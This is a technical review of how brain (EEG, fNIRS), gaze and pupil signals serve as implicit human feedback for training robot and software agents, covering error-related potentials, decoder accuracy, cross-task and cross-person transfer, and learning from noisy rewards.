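# Brain, gaze and pupil signals as implicit human feedback for training AI agents

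## Learning from people, and what can be read from brain, eyes and pupils

Implicit human feedback is information about a person's judgement or attention that a machine gets from reactions the person did not intend as instruction. When somebody watches a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can detect a brief brain response. When somebody steers the robot, their eyes settle on whatever matters for the next movement, and their pupils widen slightly with effort or surprise. Since about 2010, researchers have used such reactions to train robots and software, sometimes alongside and sometimes instead of the buttons, ratings and demonstrations people usually use to teach machines.

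### How an agent learns

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) built a task in a physics simulator. A person watches a robot arm that has to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot, past a lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread. The agent is the program that controls the arm. At every time step it receives the state, a description of the situation (such as the joint angles and the positions of the can and the obstacles), and chooses an action, here a small movement of the arm or gripper. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and the arm is in a new state. The policy is the rule that gives an action for each state.

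Reinforcement learning means improving the policy by trial and error so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. In symbols, the agent tries to maximise the return

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, single out two things that make this hard. The agent has to try unfamiliar actions in order to find good ones, while also using what it already knows. And rewards can come late: if the arm knocks over the bottle, the wrong turn may lie twenty steps back.

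Somebody also has to write the reward. The simplest choice for the can is a sparse reward, with a bonus when it arrives and a penalty for each collision. Agents learn slowly this way, because an arm that moves more or less at random almost never delivers a can. Kim and colleagues trained agents with a sparse reward for 150 attempts of 1,000 steps each, and the agents' success rate in tests was still zero in the last third of training. With a dense reward, which also gave the agent credit for staying close to an ideal path, the average success rate rose to 54%, with wide variation between runs. But whoever writes the dense reward must already know the ideal path, which is a good part of what the agent was meant to find out. Agents trained with a sparse reward can sometimes succeed if they train for longer. In a similar task with 250,000 training steps, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating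 Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, measured a 22% success rate without any human signal.

People can supply what the reward leaves out by demonstrating the task or by judging the agent's attempts. In imitation learning, the person takes the controls and carries the can a few times, and the agent learns from the recording. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from what the demonstrator saw. In learning from human feedback, the agent acts and the person judges by pressing a button, giving a rating or choosing the better of two attempts. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which attempt the person would prefer, and then train the agent to score well on it. Chatbots learn from the preferences of users and raters in much the same way.

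### Why researchers looked past buttons and ratings

Button presses, ratings and choices are explicit feedback, meaning deliberate judgements addressed to the machine. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) separates explicit from implicit feedback by channel. Explicit feedback comes through a screen or a robot's touch sensors, and implicit feedback comes from spontaneous behaviour such as facial expressions or laughter. The channel alone is not quite enough to tell them apart. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) points out that some systems that read faces and gestures require participants to adjust their expressions consciously so that the agent can use them. Feedback is implicit only if the person did not produce it in order to teach, so a smile made deliberately for a robot is explicit feedback.

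People usually complain that explicit feedback is tiring. Someone who has to press a key at every bad movement of a robot arm can do little else, and the pressing interrupts their work with the robot. How much effort implicit signals save has to be measured. Many people also don't bother to give explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

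Other people cannot press the button at all. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) argue in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* that methods based on speech or demonstration exclude people with motor or speech impairments. They add that reading faces and gestures does not help these people much, because facial expressions and gestures also require movement. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) have in mind people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively takes away movement and speech but often spares thought.

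This may be the best reason for using brain signals in particular, but most of the experiments have not involved the people it concerns. Zhang and colleagues tested ten healthy volunteers. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list systems that learn from the brain's response to errors, and every participant in their tables is healthy except one person with a spinal cord injury. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) describes a somewhat encouraging experiment from a neighbouring field, in which people with ALS using a brain-operated spelling device showed much the same responses to errors as healthy people did.

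### Passive brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface is a system that turns brain activity into input for a machine. Most early ones were substitutes for a joystick. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* (Alimardani and Hiraki, 2020) uses a common classification of these interfaces as active, reactive or passive. The user of an active interface deliberately produces a pattern of brain activity, for instance by imagining a hand movement to steer a cursor. A reactive interface presents stimuli, such as flashing letters, and reads the brain's response to them. A passive interface reads activity that occurs without the user performing a mental task. The paper's example is a system that monitors a driver and sounds an alarm when the driver grows drowsy.

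The person watching the can belongs in the passive group. Alimardani and Hiraki define passive interfaces as working without a stimulus, which fits drowsiness but not the response to a robot's mistake, since that follows a particular event. They still count error detection as passive. Chavarriaga and colleagues base the distinction on whether the user consciously modulates the signal to control something, which seems more useful for training agents.

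Even when feedback is "passive", the person still has to watch the arm and care to some extent whether it hits the bottle. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the brain's response to errors varies with engagement in the task and tends to be smaller in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it.

### What each instrument records

| Signal | What the instrument measures | Delay after an event | Strengths and limits |
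|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at electrodes on the scalp | About 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for the main response to an error | Precise in time; poor at locating the source; sensitive to eye and muscle movement |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the outer brain, by infrared light | 5 to 7 seconds | Locates activity better than EEG and tolerates movement better; slow |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes point | Almost none | Precise about place; cannot detect attention to something off to the side |
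| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | About a second | Comes from the same camera as gaze; light changes it too |

EEG (electroencephalography) picks up the summed electrical activity of large groups of nerve cells. For the can, Kim and colleagues used recordings from 32 electrodes, sampled a thousand times a second, so the timing of the activity is very precise. Its location is much less certain, because the skull and scalp smear the voltage and each electrode receives a mixture of signals from a wide area.

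fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) relies on the fact that active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs infrared light differently from oxygen-poor blood. The headband that Santaniello and colleagues used in 2025 shines light of two wavelengths through the forehead and works out the concentrations of both from what comes back. The light is instantaneous, but the blood is not, hence the delay of several seconds.

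An eye tracker is usually a camera with software that computes where a person is looking. Its output consists of fixations, which are pauses on one spot that typically last a few tenths of a second, and saccades, the fast jumps between them. Laboratory trackers use infrared light and special cameras, but Chang and colleagues used participants' own webcams to log gaze about ten times a second as the participants read chatbot answers. This required calibrating the software in every session and setting the text in large type. The same kind of camera, if it is good enough, can also measure the pupil. Mental events cause a small change in pupil size within a second or so, called the task-evoked pupil response.

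These delays matter for an agent that acts quickly. If the arm makes ten movements a second, it will have made two or three more by the time the EEG response to a bad movement appears. By the time the fNIRS response appears, it will have made fifty to seventy, and the system has to work out which of them the person was reacting to. To deal with this, Santaniello and colleagues cut the fNIRS recording into windows, generally 5 to 7 seconds long, and gave each window a single label for how well the agent was doing at the end of it. This makes fNIRS better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single movement. In their 2026 paper, they propose using fNIRS together with EEG and leave a proper treatment of the delay to future work.

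Before an agent can learn from brain recordings, a decoder (a trained classifier) has to label each stretch of signal, for example as "error" or "no error". Researchers usually train the decoder on labelled recordings from a calibration session, often separately for each person. The agent needs single-trial decoding, which means a label for one response to one movement. Such labels are often wrong because the decoder can't average out the noise over hundreds of responses, as a neuroscientist can. For most participants in the can study, the EEG decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time. The fNIRS decoders of 2025 had an average F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.67 when distinguishing good behaviour from bad, and 0.46 when distinguishing three grades.

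### Evaluation, attention and preference

A signal can do three different jobs for a learning agent. One is to evaluate whether an action was good. For example, when a robot's gripper swings within a finger's width of a bottle, the watcher's brain responds, the decoder reports a probable error, and the agent receives a lower reward. The main signal used for this has been the error-related potential, a brief EEG response to a perceived mistake. In the can study, Kim and colleagues simulated the watching by replaying EEG from twelve people who had earlier observed a different robot. Even with a live recording, the decoder might not capture the watcher's judgement. Santaniello and colleagues note that their labels were based on whether the robot's action was close to that of a near-optimal policy, and that the participant may have judged it differently.

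Gaze is the natural source of information about what mattered to a person in the scene. A person who steers the arm looks at the can, then perhaps at the gap between the bottle and the cereal box, then at the marked spot. These looks indicate which parts of the image the demonstrator used, though not whether the movement was good. This is useful when there are only a few demonstrations and a model could just as easily learn to rely on the colour of the table. *Gaze2Act* (2026), on gaze in robot manipulation, distinguishes work that uses gaze as training data from work that uses it to direct a robot live, for example to infer which object the person wants it to grasp.

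A person can prefer one action to another even when neither is a mistake. Both routes deliver the can without a collision, but one passes close to the bottle, and Kim and colleagues suppose that most people would choose the other, longer route. The recent preference studies concern text and images. Chang and colleagues predicted which of two chatbot answers a reader would prefer. Adding gaze and mouse movements to the text raised accuracy from about 55% to 64%, and mouse movements contributed more than gaze. Zhang and colleagues used EEG to decode whether people were satisfied with a generated picture, and their best decoder was 81% accurate. They used the result to decide whether to revise the picture, but did not change the model itself.

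Each instrument can do more than one of these jobs, and some systems combine instruments. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) describes a headset assistant that reads EEG when the wearer's eyes settle on something. Gaze shows where the wearer is looking, and the EEG gives evidence of whether what they see there is relevant. But a designer has to decide which job a signal is doing. A long look at the green bottle probably means that the bottle is in the way, and an agent that treated looking as a sign of liking would learn to steer towards it.

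### From cursors to chatbots

Psychologists described the scalp response to one's own errors in the early 1990s, and by the 2000s engineers were using it to cancel wrong commands in brain-operated cursors. Around 2010 Iturrate and colleagues turned it into a reward for a robot. In one early experiment, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, two people watched a simulated robot reach for one of five positions. The robot received +1 when the decoder found no error, −0.5 for a small error and −1 for a large one. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) followed a decade later. Work on gaze developed separately, using video games. AGIL (2018) trained game-playing agents with the help of human gaze, and Atari-HEAD (2019) supplied a public collection of players' eye movements and actions. *GazeAct* (2026), a collection of gaze recordings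 for robot manipulation, cites both among its forerunners. *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) extended the use of gaze to language models by adding gaze features to a reward model, although the gaze was generated by other models rather than recorded from readers. By 2025 and 2026 researchers were applying brain signals to simulated robot arms and recording real readers and viewers as they judged the output of generative models. *Мозкові хвилі стали наступним кроком до фізичного ШІ* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a trial by the data company Encord and the neuroscience start-up Zander Labs, in which a worker wears a brain-recording headset while pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. Encord plans to test whether the recordings improve its customers' robot models before deciding whether to collect more.

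## Detecting a brain's response to a machine's mistake

When the gripper swings into the green bottle, the EEG of the person watching changes within a few tenths of a second. The change is only a few microvolts, smaller than the brain's ongoing activity, so it is hard to see in a single recording. To isolate it, researchers average the EEG after many mistakes and subtract the average after correct movements. The difference is the error-related potential, or ErrP. It is usually strongest over the front and centre of the scalp (the "frontocentral" area) and consists of alternating positive and negative peaks, mostly between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the mistake becomes visible. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe three peaks in people steering a cursor with a brain-computer interface: a positive one at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one at about 250 and another large positive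 one at about 320.

Brain scans, estimates from scalp EEG and electrodes inside the skull all point to the anterior cingulate cortex as a source. This region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes helps people monitor their own actions. The response is larger when the error matters more to the task, and its size correlates with how much people slow down after a mistake. One theory holds that it reflects a prediction error, a mismatch between the outcome the brain expected and the one it got. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compute a prediction error of their own:

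$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$. The resemblance is one reason the ErrP appealed to people who train agents. But if the theory is right, the response may partly track surprise, which complicates its use as a verdict on the agent.

### Kinds of error

Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues count seven kinds of ErrP in the literature. The four in the table matter most here, and they differ in who made the mistake and how the person found out about it.

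| Kind | What happens | Peaks in typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Someone under time pressure presses the wrong key | Negative about 80 ms after the key press, then positive at 200–500 ms |
| Feedback | Someone makes a choice and then learns that it was wrong | Negative 230–330 ms after the news |
| Interaction | Someone gives a command and the machine does something else | With a cursor: positive at 200 ms, negative at 250, positive at 320, negative at 450 |
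| Observation | Someone watches a machine or another person make a mistake | With a cursor: positive at 200 ms, negative at 260, positive at 330. With a robot: positive at 300 ms, negative at 400 |

The boundaries between these kinds of error are unclear. Some researchers call it an "execution" error when a cursor departs from the direction of the joystick, but this is hard to distinguish from an interaction error. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues tried to identify which peaks define each kind of error and could not, because similar experiments had produced different peaks. This matters less to engineers than to psychologists, because a decoder can use any reliable difference between errors and correct actions, whatever the errors are called.

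Most work on training agents relies on observation errors, in which a person watches the agent make a mistake. These errors match the training situation and are easy to produce, because the experimenter can script them. However, the brain's responses to them are often the hardest to decode. An observer has less at stake than someone whose own command has gone wrong, and tends to respond more weakly. Lingelbach, Rips and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating robotic actions* that one of the positive peaks, which researchers associate with consciously recognising an error, tends to be absent when the mistake has no consequences for the observer.

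Timing also makes detection difficult. A wrong key press or a cursor jump happens at a known millisecond, but when a robot arm drifts off course, the watcher may notice early on one occasion and late on the next. The peaks in the brain's response then fall at different delays, which blurs their average and makes them harder to detect with a decoder built for a fixed delay.

Lingelbach and colleagues ran into several of these problems at once. They showed 16 people 1,000 short clips of a robot arm pressing a rod against model organs, a stand-in for cutting tissue in keyhole surgery. The participants, who had no surgical experience, silently judged whether each action was good. Lights on the organ went out if the arm had pressed hard enough in the right place. The usual early peaks did not appear. Responses to good and bad actions diverged only after about 440 milliseconds, and decoding worked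 best on the period from 1.35 to 2 seconds after the clip began. The researchers suspect that checking the position, length and pressure of each cut took up much of the participants' attention, and that the outcome mattered little to them. The lights may have contributed to this later difference, since they looked different after good and bad actions.

### From a recording to a label

A decoder needs labelled examples, so calibration starts with a machine programmed to make mistakes. In *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023) had 16 people watch a simulated robot arm carry a yellow block to a red one, past a wall, one step at a time. Before each step, a green arrow showed the direction of the shortest path. The arm then moved either with the arrow or against it. Each person saw 500 steps, of which 100 were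 wrong.

Researchers usually have the machine make mistakes 20–30% of the time. More frequent mistakes produce weaker brain responses, but a low rate leaves few examples of errors, and a classifier trained on such imbalanced data tends to favour the more common class, correct actions. Chavarriaga and colleagues found that studies often reported better recognition of correct actions than of errors, which they attribute partly to this imbalance.

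The next step is to filter the recording. Vukelić and colleagues kept only frequencies between 1 and 10 hertz, which removes drift, mains hum and most muscle activity while preserving the slow waves of the ErrP. In a live system, the filter can use only samples that have already arrived. Wyman and Hirshfield point out in *ERP-XTTN* (2026) that analyses whose filters also use later samples give accuracies that no live system can reproduce.

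Then the software cuts out a window around each action. Vukelić and colleagues used the signal from 0.2 seconds before the movement to 1 second after it, subtracted the average voltage before the movement, and gave the decoder the part from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after it. An agent that learns from such a decoder must therefore wait at least 0.8 seconds for a label. With 64 electrodes and 250 samples a second, the decoder receives 9,600 numbers per movement, far more than the 500 movements available for training.

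Spatial filters help to reduce these numbers. A spatial filter is a weighted sum of the electrodes, for example one that adds the frontocentral electrodes and subtracts activity common to the whole scalp. A popular method, xDAWN, chooses the weights $w$ so that the response to the event stands out as much as possible from everything else in the recording. In essence, it maximises

$$\frac{w^\top P P^\top w}{w^\top X X^\top w}$$

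where $P$ is the average response and $X$ the recording as a whole. The numerator is the power of the response after filtering, and the denominator is the total power. A handful of such filtered signals can replace dozens of electrodes.

The last step is to classify each window. For years, the standard approach was to describe the window with a few features, such as voltages at chosen moments, and to draw a straight boundary between the two classes with linear discriminant analysis or a support vector machine. Chavarriaga and colleagues found that such studies often reported accuracies between 70% and 80%, whichever classifier they used. Most newer work uses one of two other decoders.

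#### Covariance matrices and Riemannian geometry

Write one window as a matrix $X$, with a row for each channel and a column for each of the $T$ time samples, and shift each row so that its mean is zero. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{T-1} X X^\top$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix give the strength of each channel's signal, and the other entries show how far two channels rise and fall together. The matrix contains no information about timing, because shuffling the columns of $X$ would leave it unchanged. Researchers usually add this information by stacking the average error response on top of the window before computing the covariances. The enlarged matrix also shows how closely each channel follows the average response over time.

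Covariance matrices form a curved space, in which ordinary straight-line distances can mislead. Riemannian geometry is the mathematics of such spaces. A common measure of the distance between two covariance matrices is

$$d(A,B) = \left\lVert \log\left(A^{-1/2} B A^{-1/2}\right) \right\rVert_F$$

where $\log$ is the matrix logarithm and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If one electrode has a weak contact throughout a session, all the matrices change in the same way and the distances between them stay the same. The decoder then projects the matrices onto a flat space that touches the curved one at their average, much as a city map ignores the curvature of the Earth. Each matrix becomes an ordinary list of numbers, and a linear classifier can do the rest.

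#### EEGNet

EEGNet is a small convolutional neural network that Lawhern and colleagues designed for EEG. Its first layer slides eight filters, each half a second long, along the time axis, and during training these learn to pick out useful frequencies. For each of the eight, the next layer learns two spatial filters, which are weighted sums of the electrode signals. A further layer combines the results over time, and the last one outputs the probability of an error. The network therefore learns from the calibration data much of what an engineer would otherwise design by hand. The version that Wyman and Hirshfield tested with three electrodes had 2,017 adjustable parameters, a small number that helps when there are only a few hundred training examples.

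### How good the decoders are

Most of these studies report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". A decoder gives each window a score, and a high score means an error is likely. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct action. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of errors or on the threshold above which the system declares an error.

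A decoder's accuracy depends partly on how often errors occur. In a session with 20% errors, a decoder that always outputs "no error" would be right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of errors and the share of correct actions that the decoder classifies correctly, so the same decoder would score 50%.

In the robot-arm experiment, Vukelić and colleagues recorded nine people with 64 gel electrodes and seven with 20 dry ones, which are quicker to put on. They also repeated the gel analysis using only 16 of the electrodes. They trained a separate decoder for each person and tested it on held-out movements from the same session.

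| Decoder | Gel, 64 electrodes | Gel, 16 electrodes | Dry, 20 electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Riemannian | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| EEGNet | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

EEGNet did no worse with 16 gel electrodes than with 64, so the lower AUC with dry electrodes probably isn't due to their number. The averaged responses were about equally clear with gel and dry electrodes. Different people wore the two caps, so some of the gap in AUC could come from differences between the two groups.

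EEGNet scored 0.91 on both the examples it trained on and new ones, which is odd because decoders nearly always do worse on new examples. Here the Riemannian decoder fell from 0.96 to 0.88 and the support vector machine from 0.93 to 0.77. Vukelić and colleagues credit their measures against overfitting, such as randomly switching off half of the network's units during training. They may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the network had kept its weights from one round of testing to the next, because it would then have trained on the movements it was later tested on. EEGNet's advantage over the Riemannian decoder should be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

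An AUC of 0.84 can't be compared directly with the accuracies of 55% to 75% in other studies, because it isn't the share of actions that the decoder classifies correctly. If the scores for errors and for correct actions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.84 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 76% at the best threshold, and an AUC of 0.91 to about 83%. When mistakes are rare, a decoder with a balanced accuracy of 76% still produces many false alarms. If 100 of 500 movements were mistakes, it would flag 76 of the mistakes and also 96 correct movements, so more than half of the penalties it gave an agent would be undeserved.

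The tasks differ too, and this probably matters more than the choice of decoder. The surgical study, which Vukelić also worked on, used 64 electrodes and a Riemannian decoder much like the one in the robot-arm experiment, but its best AUC was 0.67, against 0.88 for the robot arm. The participants and some of the processing were different, but the most obvious difference is what people watched. In the robot-arm experiment, the screen showed the correct move in advance and each error had a clear starting point. Few real tasks provide such a cue. Chavarriaga and colleagues warn against ranking methods by results from different studies, because the groups are small and differences between people could easily account for the gaps.

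### New tasks

Calibrating a decoder on the task that the agent has to learn is a little circular, because somebody must know which actions are correct to label the examples, and then the agent hardly needs a human watcher. Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, therefore trained decoders on one game and used them on another. Five people watched an agent make a move every 1.5 seconds in three simple games. In Wobble, a cursor moves left or right towards a target. In Catch, a cart has to get under a falling egg. In Maze, the agent looks for a path to a fixed goal. The correct move in Catch is obvious, so its examples are easy to label.

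A Riemannian decoder trained and tested on Maze had an average AUC of 0.89. One trained on Catch and tested on Maze had 0.81, keeping about four fifths of the advantage over guessing. One trained on Wobble had only 0.69, keeping about half. In the other direction, decoders trained on Maze reached 0.79 on Catch and 0.68 on Wobble, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for decoders trained on those games themselves. Transfer works, but the choice of calibration game matters a lot, and nobody yet has a good way to predict which game will suit a new task. All three games consist of discrete moves on a small grid, so transfer to a continuously moving arm would be a bigger leap.

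Earlier work suggests that decoders lose some performance on new tasks because the timing of the brain's response changes. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe an experiment in which six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot. The response peaked at different times in the three tasks, but the size of the peaks and the general shape of the response did not differ significantly. A decoder tuned to a peak at 300 milliseconds will miss one at 400. In a related comparison, decoders that used the strength of slow brain rhythms (theta band, roughly 4 to 8 hertz) lost less performance on a new task than decoders that used the waveform itself.

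Xu and colleagues also looked at which mistakes were easiest to detect in Maze, with a larger group of participants. The decoder was right 77% of the time on average when the agent moved to a wrong square, and 72% when the mistake left the agent where it was. Nine of the ten best-detected mistakes were moves to a wrong square. The decoder's accuracy also varied about twice as much among wrong moves as among correct ones. People evidently don't respond to all errors alike, and an agent trained this way will get more feedback about the conspicuous ones.

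### New people

In all of these experiments with a decoder for each person, every user has to complete a calibration session first. A decoder that worked on new people would make that session unnecessary. Wyman and Hirshfield tested how close the field is to such a decoder under conditions meant to resemble practical use: three electrodes, filters that run in real time, and no data from the person being tested. They trained on all participants but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant.

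EEGNet did surprisingly well, with an average AUC of 0.87 for response errors in 40 people, 0.86 for recordings of 11 people from a human-robot interaction study, and 0.79 for six people watching a cursor. The lower score for the people watching a cursor fits the idea that observation errors are hard to decode, though these were separate experiments with different equipment. Results varied considerably between people, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the decoder may be of little use for some people even when the average is good.

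The paper's own decoder, ERP-XTTN, was slightly less accurate but easier to inspect. It finds the peaks in a new recording and compares them with templates made from the training group's average error response. When Wyman and Hirshfield turned the templates upside down, the AUC of the matching stage on the human-robot recordings fell from 0.81 to 0.19, which confirms that this stage was using the shape of the waves. The brain responses behind the decoder's false alarms resembled the responses to errors it caught. Responses to correct actions that it recognised as correct resembled them less. This is partly inevitable because the decoder selects by shape, but some of the false alarms could also be real brain responses to something other than a mistake by the machine.

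Foundation models have so far been disappointing at detecting error responses. These large networks learn general features of EEG from thousands of hours of recordings, and should then need only a small amount of labelled data for any particular task. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of them on 54 data sets. On the Monitoring-Errp set, tested on participants whose data had not been used in training, their balanced accuracies ranged from 0.48 to 0.53, which is about chance. EEGNet reached an AUC of 0.79 on what are probably the same recordings of people watching a cursor.

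This test was demanding because Lu and colleagues left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top, with at most 40 examples of each class per person. When they retrained the whole networks, nine of the ten ranked above EEGNet on average across the benchmark's tasks, which include sleep staging and disease detection. That average may not carry over to a response as brief as the ErrP. Four of the ten models were pretrained on a single archive of hospital EEG and may have picked up slow, sustained patterns better than a deflection lasting a fifth of a second.

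Small test groups make progress hard to measure. *NeurDuo-EEG* (2026), which describes a newer foundation model, uses a public set of recordings from 26 people who operated a brain-controlled speller and saw it pick right and wrong letters. Each of the four training runs is tested on the same ten people, who are held out from training. The spread between runs therefore shows how much the choice of training data matters. It doesn't show how the model would perform on ten other people.

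A system can also avoid calibration by working out the labels while it is in use. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe an experiment by Iturrate and colleagues in which eight people each had a target in mind on a grid of 25 squares and watched a cursor move. For every possible target, the software worked out which moves would have been mistakes, then tested whether the EEG after those moves differed consistently from the EEG after the others. The target that best explained the EEG was probably the right one, and the software used it to label each move as correct or mistaken. In simulations, ordinary calibration needed about 200 examples from each of the eight people to reach 68% accuracy. The self-calibrating system reached more correct targets than the ordinary one (6.9 against 4.0 on average), but also more wrong ones (1.5 against 0.1). The method needs a short list of possible goals,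 so it suits a grid better than an open-ended task.

### Blood oxygen as a slower alternative

fNIRS can't pick up the ErrP, because blood oxygen responds too slowly. What it may detect is a more lasting change in the front of the brain as a person watches an agent do well or badly. In a study published in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference, Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people with three tasks: a robot arm that moves a cube, the game Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags, and Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. People either watched an agent or controlled it themselves. The agents that they watched began by playing nearly perfectly. At some point an agent would switch to poor play or to very bad play and continue that way until the end of the episode.

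The decoders received 48 numbers for each window of several seconds, such as the mean and slope of each oxygen signal. Their F1 scores averaged 67% for two classes (good or bad play), compared with 50% for guessing, and 46% for three grades, compared with 33% for guessing. The best two-class score was 72%, for people watching the robot arm. The three-grade score for people watching Flappy Bird was 35%, barely above chance. Some participants said watching the games was boring, which may partly explain the low score.

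These scores come from decoders trained on other data from the same people. On new people, the decoders performed near or below chance in almost every condition. Santaniello and colleagues then added a fifth of the new person's data to the training set and reported relative gains of 17% with two classes and 41% with three. The absolute gains were modest. Averaged over the six conditions, the F1 score rose from about 0.49 to 0.55 with two classes and from 0.29 to 0.41 with three.

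The results on familiar people may be slightly inflated. Successive windows started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If some ended up in the training set and their neighbours in the test set, a decoder could do well by recognising the moment a window came from instead of the person's judgement. This might also explain why models that predicted how far an agent had strayed from good play accounted for about 80% of the variation for familiar people but failed on new ones.

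Santaniello and colleagues trained only classifiers and regression models in this study. They did not use the signals to train an agent, so it remains unknown whether labels of this quality, arriving several seconds late, would improve one.

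## Using the detected mistake as the only reward

The simplest way to train an agent with an EEG decoder is to use the decoder's label as the only reward. After each move, the agent gets a low reward for "error" or a high one for "no error". Nobody has to write a reward for the task, and no sensor has to confirm that the task is done. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010) proposed this for tasks whose reward is hard to write down or differs between users. Its decoder could distinguish several sizes of error from single EEG responses, and a robot used the resulting rewards to learn new tasks similar to the first. Iturrate's later experiments used only two labels.

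### The learning rule

Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s_t,a_t)$, for each combination of state and action. The number estimates the return from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. After every move, the agent updates one entry:

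$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The reward $r_{t+1}$ is −1 if the decoder detects an error and +1 if it doesn't. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far a single label moves the entry. Iturrate and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.1$ and started every entry at zero. Suppose the gripper is next to the green bottle and moves left, and the decoder finds no error. The entry for "left" in that position rises from 0 to 0.1, so the agent will prefer it there to moves it hasn't tried. The researchers had the agent move entirely at random at first so that it also tried the other moves, then lowered the share of random moves step by step to 20% and kept it there.

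The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.4, so a reward five steps later counts for only 1% of its value. With a sparse reward, the agent could hardly learn the early moves, because the bonus for delivering the can would have almost no influence on them. The low discount factor does little harm here because the person knows where the target is and reacts to each move as it happens. The agent can learn which move is right in a position without waiting to see how the attempt ends.

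### Why a mediocre decoder can be enough

Most EEG decoders mislabel a sizeable share of moves. Let $s$ (without a subscript, so not a state) be the decoder's sensitivity, the share of mistakes it detects, and let $c$ be its specificity, the share of correct actions it labels as correct. The arithmetic is easiest with a reward of 1 for "no error" and 0 for "error". A correct action then earns $c$ on average. A wrong action earns something only when the decoder misses the mistake, so its average is $1-s$. The difference is

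$$c-(1-s) = s+c-1$$

The gap in average reward between right and wrong actions is 1 with a perfect decoder and 0 with one that guesses. If the decoder is right 74% of the time on both mistakes and correct actions, the gap is 0.48. As long as the gap is above 0, the right action gets a higher average reward, so an agent that collects enough labels can find it. Using rewards of +1 and −1 doesn't change this, because it doubles both the gap and the noise.

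Repetition makes up for the smaller gap. Suppose the person sees the same move in the same position five times, and the decoder's errors are independent. The chance that at least three of the five labels are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.74^k\,0.26^{5-k} \approx 0.89$$

With a decoder that is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five labels is right only 68% of the time, and it would take about 35 labels to get back to 89%. A moderately better decoder can therefore greatly reduce the time a person has to spend watching the agent.

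Developers of language models have a similar problem when they reward a model using automatic tests that sometimes pass wrong answers or fail right ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome depends on the sign of $s+c-1$, known as Youden's index. The model improves if the index is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative. In their theory, as long as the index is positive, noise changes only how fast the model learns, not where it ends up. Their experiments with a small model that writes Python code showed the predicted reversal at zero.

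Other coding runs, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), fit this fairly well. The best average test score was 0.89 when the grader was wrong 5% of the time in each direction, 0.85 when it was wrong 40% of the time, and 0.78 at 50%, where the grades carry no information about correctness. Each figure comes from only one or two runs. A language model can also practise on many thousands of answers, while a person watching a robot supplies one label every few seconds, so if the agent learns slowly enough, the person will get tired before it performs well.

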